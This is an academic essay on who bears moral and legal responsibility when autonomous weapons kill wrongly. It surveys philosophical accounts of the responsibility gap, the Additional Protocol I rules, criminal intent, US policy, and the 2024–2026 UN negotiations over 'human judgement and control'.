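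Being "responsible" for a harm can mean causing it, having to answer for it, deserving blame for it or owing repair. If no one is responsible in one of these senses, someone may still be responsible in another. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) similarly distinguishes causal responsibility, which volcanoes and robots can have, from moral responsibility, which only people can have. Miller adds institutional responsibility, which people have because of their jobs.

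Finding the cause of a death doesn't establish who is morally responsible for it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability. A weapon's log might record which software version selected a truck as a target and which sensor reading triggered the selection, but not whether anyone should have prevented the attack.

Sometimes there is no log of what a drone did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that when jamming cuts off a drone behind enemy lines, it can be impossible to verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. A commander might then be fully to blame though no one could prove it. Better recording equipment could partly close this gap in the evidence.

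### From learning machines to killer robots

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies that baffle their programmers. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the resulting moral problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. In Simpson and Müller's summary of his view, the gap arises when designers build a system that adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, so nobody can fully predict what it will do. For example, a munition that keeps learning during a campaign might start classifying ambulances as troop carriers, even though the version its engineers tested did not.

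In 2007 Sparrow described a narrower gap. Sparrow's bombed column requires a machine that is more than unpredictable, one that acts for reasons and can revise its own beliefs and values. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, counts the argument among the most popular in-principle objections to autonomous weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may wage war only if people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
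2. They cannot justly hold the programmers or the commander responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. They cannot hold the weapon responsible either.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow supports the first step partly by appealing to respect. The relatives of someone who dies in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Sparrow also argues on practical grounds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying the people who committed them, and that wars without prosecutions would be much worse. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible, and thinks anti-personnel mines are already like this.

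### The programmer, the commander and the machine

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but Sparrow gives two reasons why they might not be to blame. They may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. An autonomous system can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for these choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

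Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. Sparrow thinks this works for weapons that are merely unreliable, since an artillery officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But armies want autonomous weapons because these weapons are supposed to choose targets well. If a weapon makes its own choices, the commander's orders influence those choices but don't determine them, so she would be taking the blame for decisions she did not control.

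The remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow imagines docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it, but thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine could suffer. Its suffering would also have to matter morally, so that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they owed it something. An army would gain little by sending such machines to war in place of soldiers, because it would have to care about their deaths too.

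Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. A child soldier makes real decisions, so the adults in charge don't fully control what happens, but the child doesn't understand enough to be responsible for it. Sparrow expects that, for the foreseeable future, sophisticated weapons will also act without full human control and be unable to bear responsibility. If nobody answers for the deaths they cause, using them is unfair to the people killed. Making the commander answer for them would be unfair to her, because what happened was beyond her control.

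### Whether the killer's autonomy excuses the commander

Sparrow's argument relies on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This claim is too strong. If a crime boss hires a killer, the killer acts autonomously, but both of them are fully to blame for the murder.

Sparrow could reply that the boss ordered the murder, whereas nobody ordered the aircraft to bomb soldiers who were surrendering. But suppose an officer tells a soldier with a history of killing prisoners to guard some prisoners and not to hurt them. If he kills them, the officer shares the blame because she had reason to expect it, and his autonomy doesn't change that.

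Simpson and Müller make a similar point about child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give people dangerous tools they are not competent to use, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. On this view, senior officers and politicians are responsible for the bombing of the column, because they sent a machine that was not fit to make the decision.

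That is fair if the machine was unfit. But if years of tests had shown that the aircraft respected surrenders more reliably than human pilots did, sending it would be more like sending a pilot with a spotless record than like arming a child. If such a pilot bombed the column, most people would blame him and not the officer who sent him, but the aircraft has no pilot to blame.

Simpson and Müller accept that there can be killings in civilian life for which nobody is fully morally responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in England. Simpson and Müller think nobody was fully morally responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. The same seems true of a killing by the well-tested aircraft. The officer would still have to answer for sending it, by explaining what she knew and why she trusted it.

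### Bridges, pills and tolerance levels

For simpler weapons, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a "tolerance level", which is how reliable something has to be. A bridge, for example, might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If it collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck onto it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years rainstorm causes the collapse, and strengthening the bridge against it would have wasted money, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

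Medicines are similar, except that one bad result shows very little about whether the drug is as safe as it should be. Suppose regulators accept that a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in 1 patient in 1,000. If the drug meets that standard, the company has done nothing wrong by selling it, but it may still owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates.

Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for weapons in the same way. Public authorities must decide how reliably a weapon has to avoid people who are not legitimate targets, engineers must meet that standard, and commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Anyone who fails in these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, the weapon may still kill, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody is to blame for that death. Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness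 gap" and think it can be acceptable.

One might object that civilians never agreed to this risk and gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing ways of distributing a risk of death among 20 million people, starting from examples by the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
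| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Reduce everyone's risk unequally | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than reducing everyone's risk equally, but it seems wrong because a million people become five times as likely to die for everyone else's benefit. The unequal reduction, by contrast, leaves nobody worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think robots could reduce risk unequally in this way. The attacking army's soldiers would face no risk, while civilians on the other side would face less risk than they do from human soldiers.

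They therefore require that robots expose those civilians to less risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. The comparison is between whole operations, so a lower error rate would not be enough if the robots went on many more patrols. The second requirement is stricter than the one for bridges, where cost also counts. That seems reasonable, because people who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually choose another route.

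If the column died because of a malfunction, responsibility under this approach depends on whether the regulators, engineers or commander failed in their duties. Soldiers who have surrendered should count as civilians for this purpose, since nobody may attack them. A commander is to blame for sending a munition that could not recognise surrender into a place where soldiers were likely to surrender. This approach seems right for the weapons armies have now.

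The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* objects that the approach doesn't work for machines that really choose. An army might train its soldiers so well that they commit fewer crimes than any soldiers before them. If one of them still murdered a prisoner, nobody would dismiss the murder as within tolerance, because the soldier chose to do it. The objection is sound, but it applies only to machines that choose as the soldier does. If the aircraft doesn't, then no matter how well it explains its revenge attack, the attack is a terrible malfunction.

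### Joint responsibility

Miller denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, though there may be a legal one. If a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable, the politicians and commanders who decide to use it know this or should. They are morally responsible if it does unjust harm, and so are designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information.

Miller calls this joint responsibility and illustrates it with an ordinary drone strike. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They kill the man together, so they share moral responsibility for the killing, and each is also responsible for doing their own job properly. Miller would hold the people behind the bombed column responsible in a similar way.

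Whether this is fair depends on what they should have known. The truck driver also knew that driving sometimes kills children, but this made her responsible for driving carefully, not blameworthy for the accident. Likewise, a commander who knows that one strike in 10,000 will go wrong is answerable for taking that risk, but she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. Under Miller's account, therefore, somebody has to answer for the column but may not deserve blame for it.

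Sharing responsibility also requires a limit on who is included. The Zaporizhzhia drone steered itself with a widely available Nvidia chip. The chip's designers helped to cause the deaths, but so did the people who mined the copper for its wiring. It seems sensible to include only people who could foresee the use and had some power over it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies that build these weapons to be liable and states that use unpredictable ones to have enforceable duties. Liability is much more reasonable for a company that writes targeting software than for one that sells general-purpose chips.

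When hundreds of people share responsibility, each can also feel that it belongs to someone else. An engineer may say she only wrote the tracking code, and an officer may say he only approved the search area. Miller proposes assigning duties to particular jobs beforehand. One named officer could certify that a weapon recognises surrender, and another could check whether enemy soldiers in the area are likely to give up. If the weapon then bombed a column of surrendering soldiers, it would be clearer whom to question.

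Miller holds that collective responsibility belongs to the group's members, though it may also justify penalties against the institution. *AI and the future of IR* argues that formal organisations, unlike current machines, can be moral agents in their own right. Holding the organisation responsible has a practical advantage, because officers retire and die, while an army usually still exists decades later and has a budget. The dead soldiers' families could therefore expect an explanation and compensation from the state even if no officer had acted wrongly. But if an officer was reckless, compensation paid by taxpayers is a poor substitute for punishing that officer.

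### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard think it would be unfair to blame people for effects they neither intended nor could have foreseen. They also reject holding senior officers responsible simply because of their rank, since this could turn officers into scapegoats. They propose instead that people accept responsibility voluntarily, through what they call a "moral gambit". Someone who designs, develops or uses an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something unexpected, hopes that it won't, and agrees beforehand to take the blame if it does.

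Nobody can order a person to take the gambit, and it can't simply be part of someone's job. Whoever takes it must understand the weapon and the place where it will operate. Taddeo and Blanchard recommend that armies help by buying systems people can interpret, recording how they were developed, and setting up a process for making amends.

They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the commander would be risking other people's lives. The gambit therefore cannot make anyone properly responsible for bombing the column. They would say that nobody should have launched the aircraft. That answer gives some help in preventing another attack, but it does very little for the families.

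Taddeo and Blanchard also draw an odd line between lethal and non-lethal weapons, based on the weapon's purpose. A weapon meant to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it might kill someone. By that standard, the Zaporizhzhia drone, which killed three people, would seem to be non-lethal. They do require armies to reduce the risk of deaths as far as possible, which the drone's operators plainly did not do.

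More basically, accepting responsibility can't make someone blameworthy for something that was not her fault. A woman who confesses to a murder her brother committed doesn't become guilty of it. But if she guarantees his loan and he fails to repay it, she owes the bank the money, even though she did nothing wrong. The gambit seems more like the loan guarantee. By accepting responsibility, an officer can take on a duty to explain and make amends, even if the killing was not her fault.

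Such an arrangement is still worth having, and it has a precedent. A navy captain has to answer for a ship that runs aground while he is asleep, and knows this when he takes command. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes something similar for decisions to go to war, in which one actor takes responsibility for what an AI system decides. These arrangements give a victim's family someone to question, but a government might find a junior officer willing to accept responsibility and let everyone else off. Taddeo and Blanchard try to prevent this by asking everyone who knowingly helps to build or use the weapon to take the gambit of accepting responsibility.

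### Blaming the aircraft

The Gradient argues that future robots could deserve blame and something like punishment, an option that most people find absurd. It supposes that Sparrow's aircraft knew of a recent incident in which enemy troops had pretended to surrender and then opened fire, and that it decided to bomb the column rather than take that risk again.

According to The Gradient, a robot will have to learn from people's criticism to be useful among them. It will therefore need "machine guilt", an internal state that records that the robot did wrong and how seriously, and changes how it judges similar situations. This state need not be painful. It resembles the guilt score in Arkin's prototype, except that it would respond to human blame.

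People blame wrongdoers to tell them that they did wrong and to get them to admit it. The Gradient argues that if a robot can do wrong, admit it and change, then blaming it can serve this purpose, so the robot deserves blame. People could punish the robot by disabling or destroying it in a way that expressed condemnation. The Gradient concedes that this might not strictly be punishment, because the robot would feel nothing. But it could still have some of the benefits of punishing people, such as teaching the offender and showing the enemy that the army took the deaths seriously.

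On this account, the aircraft is morally responsible for killing the soldiers in the column. That seems less fair to the soldiers' families than to the aircraft, which loses nothing it cares about. If an army destroyed the aircraft in front of the families, the army would lose some money, but the aircraft would not suffer. The families might reasonably feel that the army had held a ceremony instead of an investigation.

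It is also unclear what the army should destroy, since any other aircraft with the same software would presumably have bombed the column too. Correcting the software would make more sense. The Gradient admits that engineers could design robots to learn from being told they did wrong, without any punishment. Punishing the robot would then mainly be for people's benefit.

People may well want to hold a machine responsible. The Gradient describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that participants had lost a game. Afterwards, 65% of participants thought the robot was at least somewhat accountable, whereas nobody thought this of a vending machine. The experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71% of participants believed it was acting on its own. Many were therefore blaming a robot for something that people had done.

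The main danger of blaming the aircraft is that people may then blame the wrong human, or no human at all. The philosopher John Danaher, whose work The Gradient discusses, worries that if people want revenge and punishing a robot doesn't satisfy them, they will look for a human scapegoat. The opposite mistake is just as likely, because a careless army would find it convenient to blame its aircraft. People can legitimately correct the machine, but doing so should never end the inquiry into who sent it.

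### Who gets the credit

Suppose the aircraft detects the white flags, holds its fire and guards the column until soldiers arrive. If nobody deserves blame when the aircraft bombs the column, it may seem that nobody deserves praise when the aircraft spares it. This problem, sometimes called a merit gap, follows naturally from Sparrow's view that being responsible means being properly open to praise and reward as well as blame and punishment.

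Having no one to praise for a good outcome matters much less than having no one to blame for a wrongful death, since the first gives nobody grounds for complaint. Still, comparing the two exposes the tempting inconsistency of taking credit for a weapon's successes while blaming its software for its failures. A general who accepts praise for an accurate new weapon usually means that he deserves credit for choosing it, testing it and using it carefully. If so, he also has to answer for those decisions when the weapon kills the wrong people.

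### Whether this is the right question

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks that much of the discussion of responsible military AI has the wrong focus. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz wrote that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from high-speed warfare. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz argues that the many writers on the responsibility gap have not resolved it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. They mostly ask how to design responsible systems and make them comply with the law, though a lawful act can still be wrong.

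Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. To be responsible in this sense is to answer to other people, including those whom an attack affects, and to regard them as human beings rather than data. The origin of a word proves little about ethics, but the families of the soldiers in the column would want this kind of responsibility, and a certificate showing that the aircraft had passed its tests would not provide it.

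Schwarz would ask whether what people are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law. But this question can't replace the legal one, because an officer deciding whether to launch a munition needs to know whether it can recognise surrender, and a prediction about the future of war won't help her. Schwarz's question is also very hard to answer, since new weapons can deter wars as well as encourage them.

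But it does draw attention to government ministers, whom Sparrow leaves out when he considers whether the programmer, the commander or the machine is responsible. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that weapons that give their owners so much power might make governments too willing to go to war, and that their argument doesn't address this. If a government started an unjust war because it could fight without risking its soldiers, the ministers who chose that war would be to blame for it, even if every strike hit a lawful target.

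## What the laws of war require of human judgement

An attack can hit a lawful target and still be illegal. Suppose an officer shells a building without finding out what it is, and it turns out to be an enemy barracks. No civilian dies, but she has broken the laws of war, because an attacker must do what is feasible to verify a target before firing. Another officer who checks carefully but kills a family, through a mistake that nobody in her position could have avoided, has probably obeyed the law.

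The law therefore covers how people decide to attack as well as what the attack does. Governments disagree about how this applies to autonomous weapons. Some think a person must judge whether each attack is lawful, while others think it is enough that the attacks comply with the rules, whatever process the weapon uses. In September 2026, diplomats in Geneva spent much of a week arguing over whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement".

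### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it, but its core rules bind them as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally required.

| Rule | What someone must assess | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (Article 57) | Whether the target is a military objective | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Before the attack |
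| Choice of weapon and method (Article 57) | Which feasible option would harm civilians least | The same people | Before the attack |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | The same people | Before deciding to launch |
| Cancellation (Article 57) | Whether it has become apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | The article names nobody | Until the attack is over |
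| Constant care (Article 57) | How to spare civilians | The article names nobody | Throughout military operations |

The people who "plan or decide upon an attack" are human beings, as governments broadly accept. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's group of governmental experts, included the principle that the laws of war impose obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

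The rule on cancellation is harder to apply. Suppose a munition's camera records a school bus pulling up beside its target. An officer watching the video would have to call off the attack, but if nobody is watching, the bus has not become apparent to anyone. Engineers could program the munition to abort when it detects a bus. If it did so reliably, it would protect the children as well as the officer could, and there seems to be no good reason for the law to prohibit its use.

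Article 36 requires a state to determine, when it develops or buys a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This is difficult if nobody can foresee how the weapon will behave in a situation its engineers did not test.

Even the rule of distinction requires interpretation. An object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank is military by nature, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning is military by use and may be full of commuters by the afternoon. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives a similar example and recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles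 and warships.

Judging whether a person may be attacked is harder still. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) discusses the Red Cross's guidance on when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities and so loses protection from attack. The civilian's act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, usually to one side's military operations. It must cause that harm in a single step, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be designed to help one side at the expense of the other.

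The case of the girl with the goats shows how much interpretation these conditions require. Her radio reports could have helped the Taliban attack Scharre's team, so they probably met the first condition. They met the second if the Taliban were using them to direct an attack, but perhaps not if the Taliban were only collecting news from villagers. They would not have met the third if she was warning her family to stay away from armed strangers. The soldiers had little evidence from which to infer who was receiving her reports and why.

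If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. It does not give a percentage, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply, as people do when they set the threshold for Arkin's robot.

### A truck beside a market

In the earlier example, an army truck full of shells is parked beside a street market at noon. The market closes at two, and a commander can attack with a large bomb or a small missile. The table works through her decision with invented figures. A step counts as measurement if facts could show that the answer was wrong, and as evaluation if the answer depends on how much something matters.

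| Step | Answer | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the truck is carrying shells? | 95% | Measurement |
| Is that certain enough? | Yes | Evaluation |
| How likely is each weapon to destroy the truck? | Bomb 90%, missile 70% | Measurement |
| How many civilians would each weapon be expected to kill? | Bomb: 40 people in range × 15% = 6. Missile: 10 people in range × 20% = 2 | Measurement |
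| What would change by two o'clock? | There is a 30% chance that the truck will have left. If it is still there, one person will be in the missile's range | Measurement |
| Is it better to wait? | Perhaps | Evaluation |
| What will the enemy do with the shells? | Fire them at a town that the commander's army is defending | Measurement |
| How valuable is it to prevent that? | Very | Evaluation |
| Would two civilian deaths be excessive? | Perhaps not | Evaluation |

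Software could take all the measurements, and might do so better than a tired officer. It could calculate that waiting would reduce the expected deaths from the missile from 2 to 0.14, and the chance of destroying the truck from 70% to 49%. But no calculation from these figures can show whether the reduction in deaths is worth the lower chance of success. That depends on how much the commander should value the civilians in the market and the people in the town.

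Article 51 gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. In the Galić case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Two reasonable commanders might disagree about the truck without either breaking the law.

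A machine could learn from many commanders' decisions and give an answer that a reasonable commander might have given. That would be an achievement, but it would not settle whether a machine is allowed to make the decision. Judges use the tribunal's test to assess an attack afterwards, and the judges in 2003 had no reason to consider attacks that no person had decided on.

A commander can also make the evaluation beforehand. She might program a munition to attack ammunition trucks only if the expected civilian death toll is no more than two. That limit expresses her judgement, but it can go out of date. If a ceasefire begins, destroying a truck achieves almost nothing, so even one civilian death would be excessive. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that the person using the weapon therefore has to assess proportionality at the time of a specific attack, rather than long before it.

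This argument is persuasive for a munition that searches a town for hours, but much less so for a gun that shoots down missiles. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September debate, Singapore pointed out that incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. Very little that matters to the decision is likely to change in those seconds, so an officer's judgement when she switches the gun on should still be sound when it fires.

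### Whether the law implies a human judge

Asaro argues that the law already contains an implicit requirement for human judgement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Applying the laws of war takes interpretation, which can vary from one day to the next even within the same conflict.
2. The law therefore does not impose a particular calculation on combatants. It imposes a duty to consider deliberately what their options could cost in lives and property.
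3. An automated process can calculate but cannot fulfil this duty.
4. So nobody may let an automated process start using lethal force unless a person has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case".

Asaro contrasts the laws of war with the rules of chess, which a computer can apply without interpreting anything. Asaro also rejects treating soldiers and robots as black boxes and calling whichever makes fewer legal mistakes more ethical. Whether a machine ought to make the decision is a moral question, separate from the empirical question of whether it could perform acceptably.

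The second step is largely right. The officer who shelled an unknown building broke the law by failing to check, even though checking would not have changed the result. But she may meet the duty to verify by relying on a scout or a radar instead of looking at the building herself, so she could presumably rely on software too, as long as she has good reason to trust it.

The fourth step goes too far as an account of existing law. Nobody makes a decision about the particular person who steps on a landmine. Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, but they did so through a new treaty. Older rules, which still bind some states outside the ban, restrict the use of these mines without forbidding them altogether. That would be odd if the law had always required a human decision about each killing. Asaro acknowledges that mines are a precursor of autonomous weapons, and wants states to write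 the requirement for human judgement into a treaty. A treaty would be a good way to create this requirement even if the law does not yet contain it.

Israel took almost the opposite view at the September talks. Its delegate said the text should focus on "the legal outcome" that the laws of war require, rather than particular decision-making processes. Israel regards existing law as sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities and denies that the law requires a human determination for each use. This view explains why mines and artillery can be lawful, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which requires people to verify, choose and weigh before they attack.

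The same Israeli delegate said that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its parameters, plan its mission and activate it, which makes Israel's position less extreme in practice than it sounds. Israel and Asaro both leave room for human judgement, but they disagree about how specific it must be and how close to the killing it must occur.

The Red Cross takes a position between them. It told the September talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. In its view, this follows from existing rules, which require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do.

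The best reading of Additional Protocol I seems to be that an officer does not have to approve every target, but may not launch a weapon whose effects she cannot foresee well enough to judge. A gunner cannot steer a shell after firing it, but she can predict roughly where it will land and who is likely to be there. If she cannot predict what a munition will attack, she cannot assess whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

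### How large an attack can be

Suppose an officer sends 50 munitions over a province for six hours. A single judgement before the launch might satisfy the law if the whole operation counts as one attack. But if each strike is a separate attack, she would have to make many judgements, most of them about targets nobody has found yet.

Article 49 defines attacks only as "acts of violence against the adversary", which leaves open how large a single attack can be. Some states, including Britain, declared when they joined the treaty that military advantage means the advantage from an attack as a whole and not from its isolated parts, which supports a broad view of what counts as one attack. But Article 51 forbids an attacker to bombard several clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one. An officer who calls a whole town her objective must therefore still consider the separate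 targets within it.

That rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it gives little guidance for deserts or the open sea. A sensible limit would be that no attack is larger than one person can realistically assess at one time. The munition searching the valley for a single armoured brigade might fall within this limit, but the 50 munitions over a province would not.

Norway's delegate said at the talks that a determination before activation can be enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway did not conclude that someone must control the weapon continuously. But if the law requires a new judgement at some point, people must be able to act on it then. For a long search, someone probably has to be able to call the munitions back.

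### Crimes that require a guilty mind

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must establish both the forbidden act and the required state of mind, or *mens rea*. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, that state of mind is usually intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

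A pilot who sees the white flags on Sparrow's surrendering column and bombs it anyway commits a war crime, because he knows the soldiers have surrendered. If an ordinary autonomous munition hits the column instead, its camera may have recorded the flags, but no person knew about them. The officer who launched it an hour earlier did not intend to kill surrendering soldiers or know that she would, so replacing the pilot with the munition removes the person whose knowledge would have made the killing a crime.

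*Warfare* points out that the officer did choose to activate the weapon, and she may be more plausibly guilty than the weapon itself. If she launched it to kill civilians, the law can treat her as it would if she had used a rifle. But a court may find it unfair to convict her for something the weapon did unpredictably.

The hardest cases involve recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose the officer knows that the munition mistakenly attacks civilians in one launch out of 20, and she launches it over a town anyway. The International Criminal Court has generally not treated awareness of a mere risk as enough for intent. Additional Protocol I refers to attacking civilians "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this includes recklessness. Whether the officer is guilty may therefore depend on which court tries her.

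If she launches 100 of these munitions and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one will attack civilians is 99.4%. A prosecutor could argue that she knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer could reply that she expected each munition to work when she launched it.

Prosecutors might also turn to command responsibility, under which a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no guilty mind. Asaro warns that autonomous weapons could therefore shield commanders from responsibility for what might otherwise have been a war crime.

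The doctrine would still apply to a general who let her officers use the weapons to murder civilians, because the officers would have committed a crime. It would not apply to an accident in which no one committed a crime.

Governments could narrow this gap in the criminal law more easily than they could settle who deserves moral blame. They could make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly, and military courts in many countries can already punish negligence. If a state's armed forces violate Additional Protocol I, the state must also pay compensation where the case demands it, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would have required states to ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents, but it did not create a new offence.

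### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the 2012 version, and the Pentagon kept it in the January 2023 version.

The directive requires judgement "over the use of force", which is different from control over each shot. A captain who turns on a ship's defensive gun because missiles are approaching has made a judgement about using force, although the gun then picks its own targets. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that the appropriate level of human judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

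The word "appropriate" rules out very little by itself, because an army could call almost any arrangement appropriate. The directive's other requirements are more useful. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, although some defensive systems are exempt and the Pentagon can waive the review in an urgent case.

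A government sets these requirements for itself and can change them without asking any other country. The April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine did not itself change the directive, which is a separate document. But the doctrine's move towards people monitoring AI is easy to reconcile with the directive, because someone could describe monitoring as an appropriate level of judgement, even though a person who monitors or approves strikes may not really be judging them.

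### The argument over word order

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as discussions went on.

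The central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and its legal force declined over time. The draft of November 2024 would have prohibited the use of weapons that operated without it, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the Chair later moved the phrase out of the section on existing law and into one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. By December 2025, the draft stated that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law, and that states "should" ensure it through measures including these:

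- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the system significantly changing its mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself
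- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only

These measures are more informative than the phrase "context-appropriate judgement" because an officer can tell whether a munition has a time limit, even if she doesn't know what the phrase means.

At the final session, which began on August 31, 2026, the Chair proposed reversing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the original order, "human" describes both nouns, but in the new one it may describe only "judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to apply "human" to both. Pakistan feared that the new order would suggest a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed the change because it thought the original phrase implied continuous human control over the weapon. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the control a weapon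 needs, and that the essential thing is for people to make the legal judgements.

Britain is right that some controls are technical. A fuel tank that runs dry after 20 minutes limits a munition more reliably than a distracted operator would. But a person chose the size of the tank, so this is a weak reason to drop the word "human" from "human control".

The Chair's proposal also let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. Israel objected that this condition might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan had the opposite worry, that a good-faith prediction would satisfy the condition even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan's objection is stronger, because care before the launch does not help an officer stop a munition that has started attacking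 the wrong trucks.

### The report of September 4

Some compromises came from deleting text. On September 3, the Chair removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations.

The next day, the Chair stopped the clock so the meeting could continue into the night. The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on September 4. Its wording on the human role is "control and human judgment". Presenting the report the following week, the Chair said these are required to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them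 "directly or indirectly".

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed this requirement but criticised how Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These are serious losses. Someone who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot judge whether its effects will be lawful. The Chair said, however, that the report still requires that people be able to understand the anticipated effects.

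Human Rights Watch also complained that the report now covers only the laws of war rather than all international law. The Chair's description suggests that less was lost. When the United States proposed similar wording during the talks, Norway understood it to include human rights law insofar as it applies in armed conflict. But such wording would not protect protesters in peacetime.

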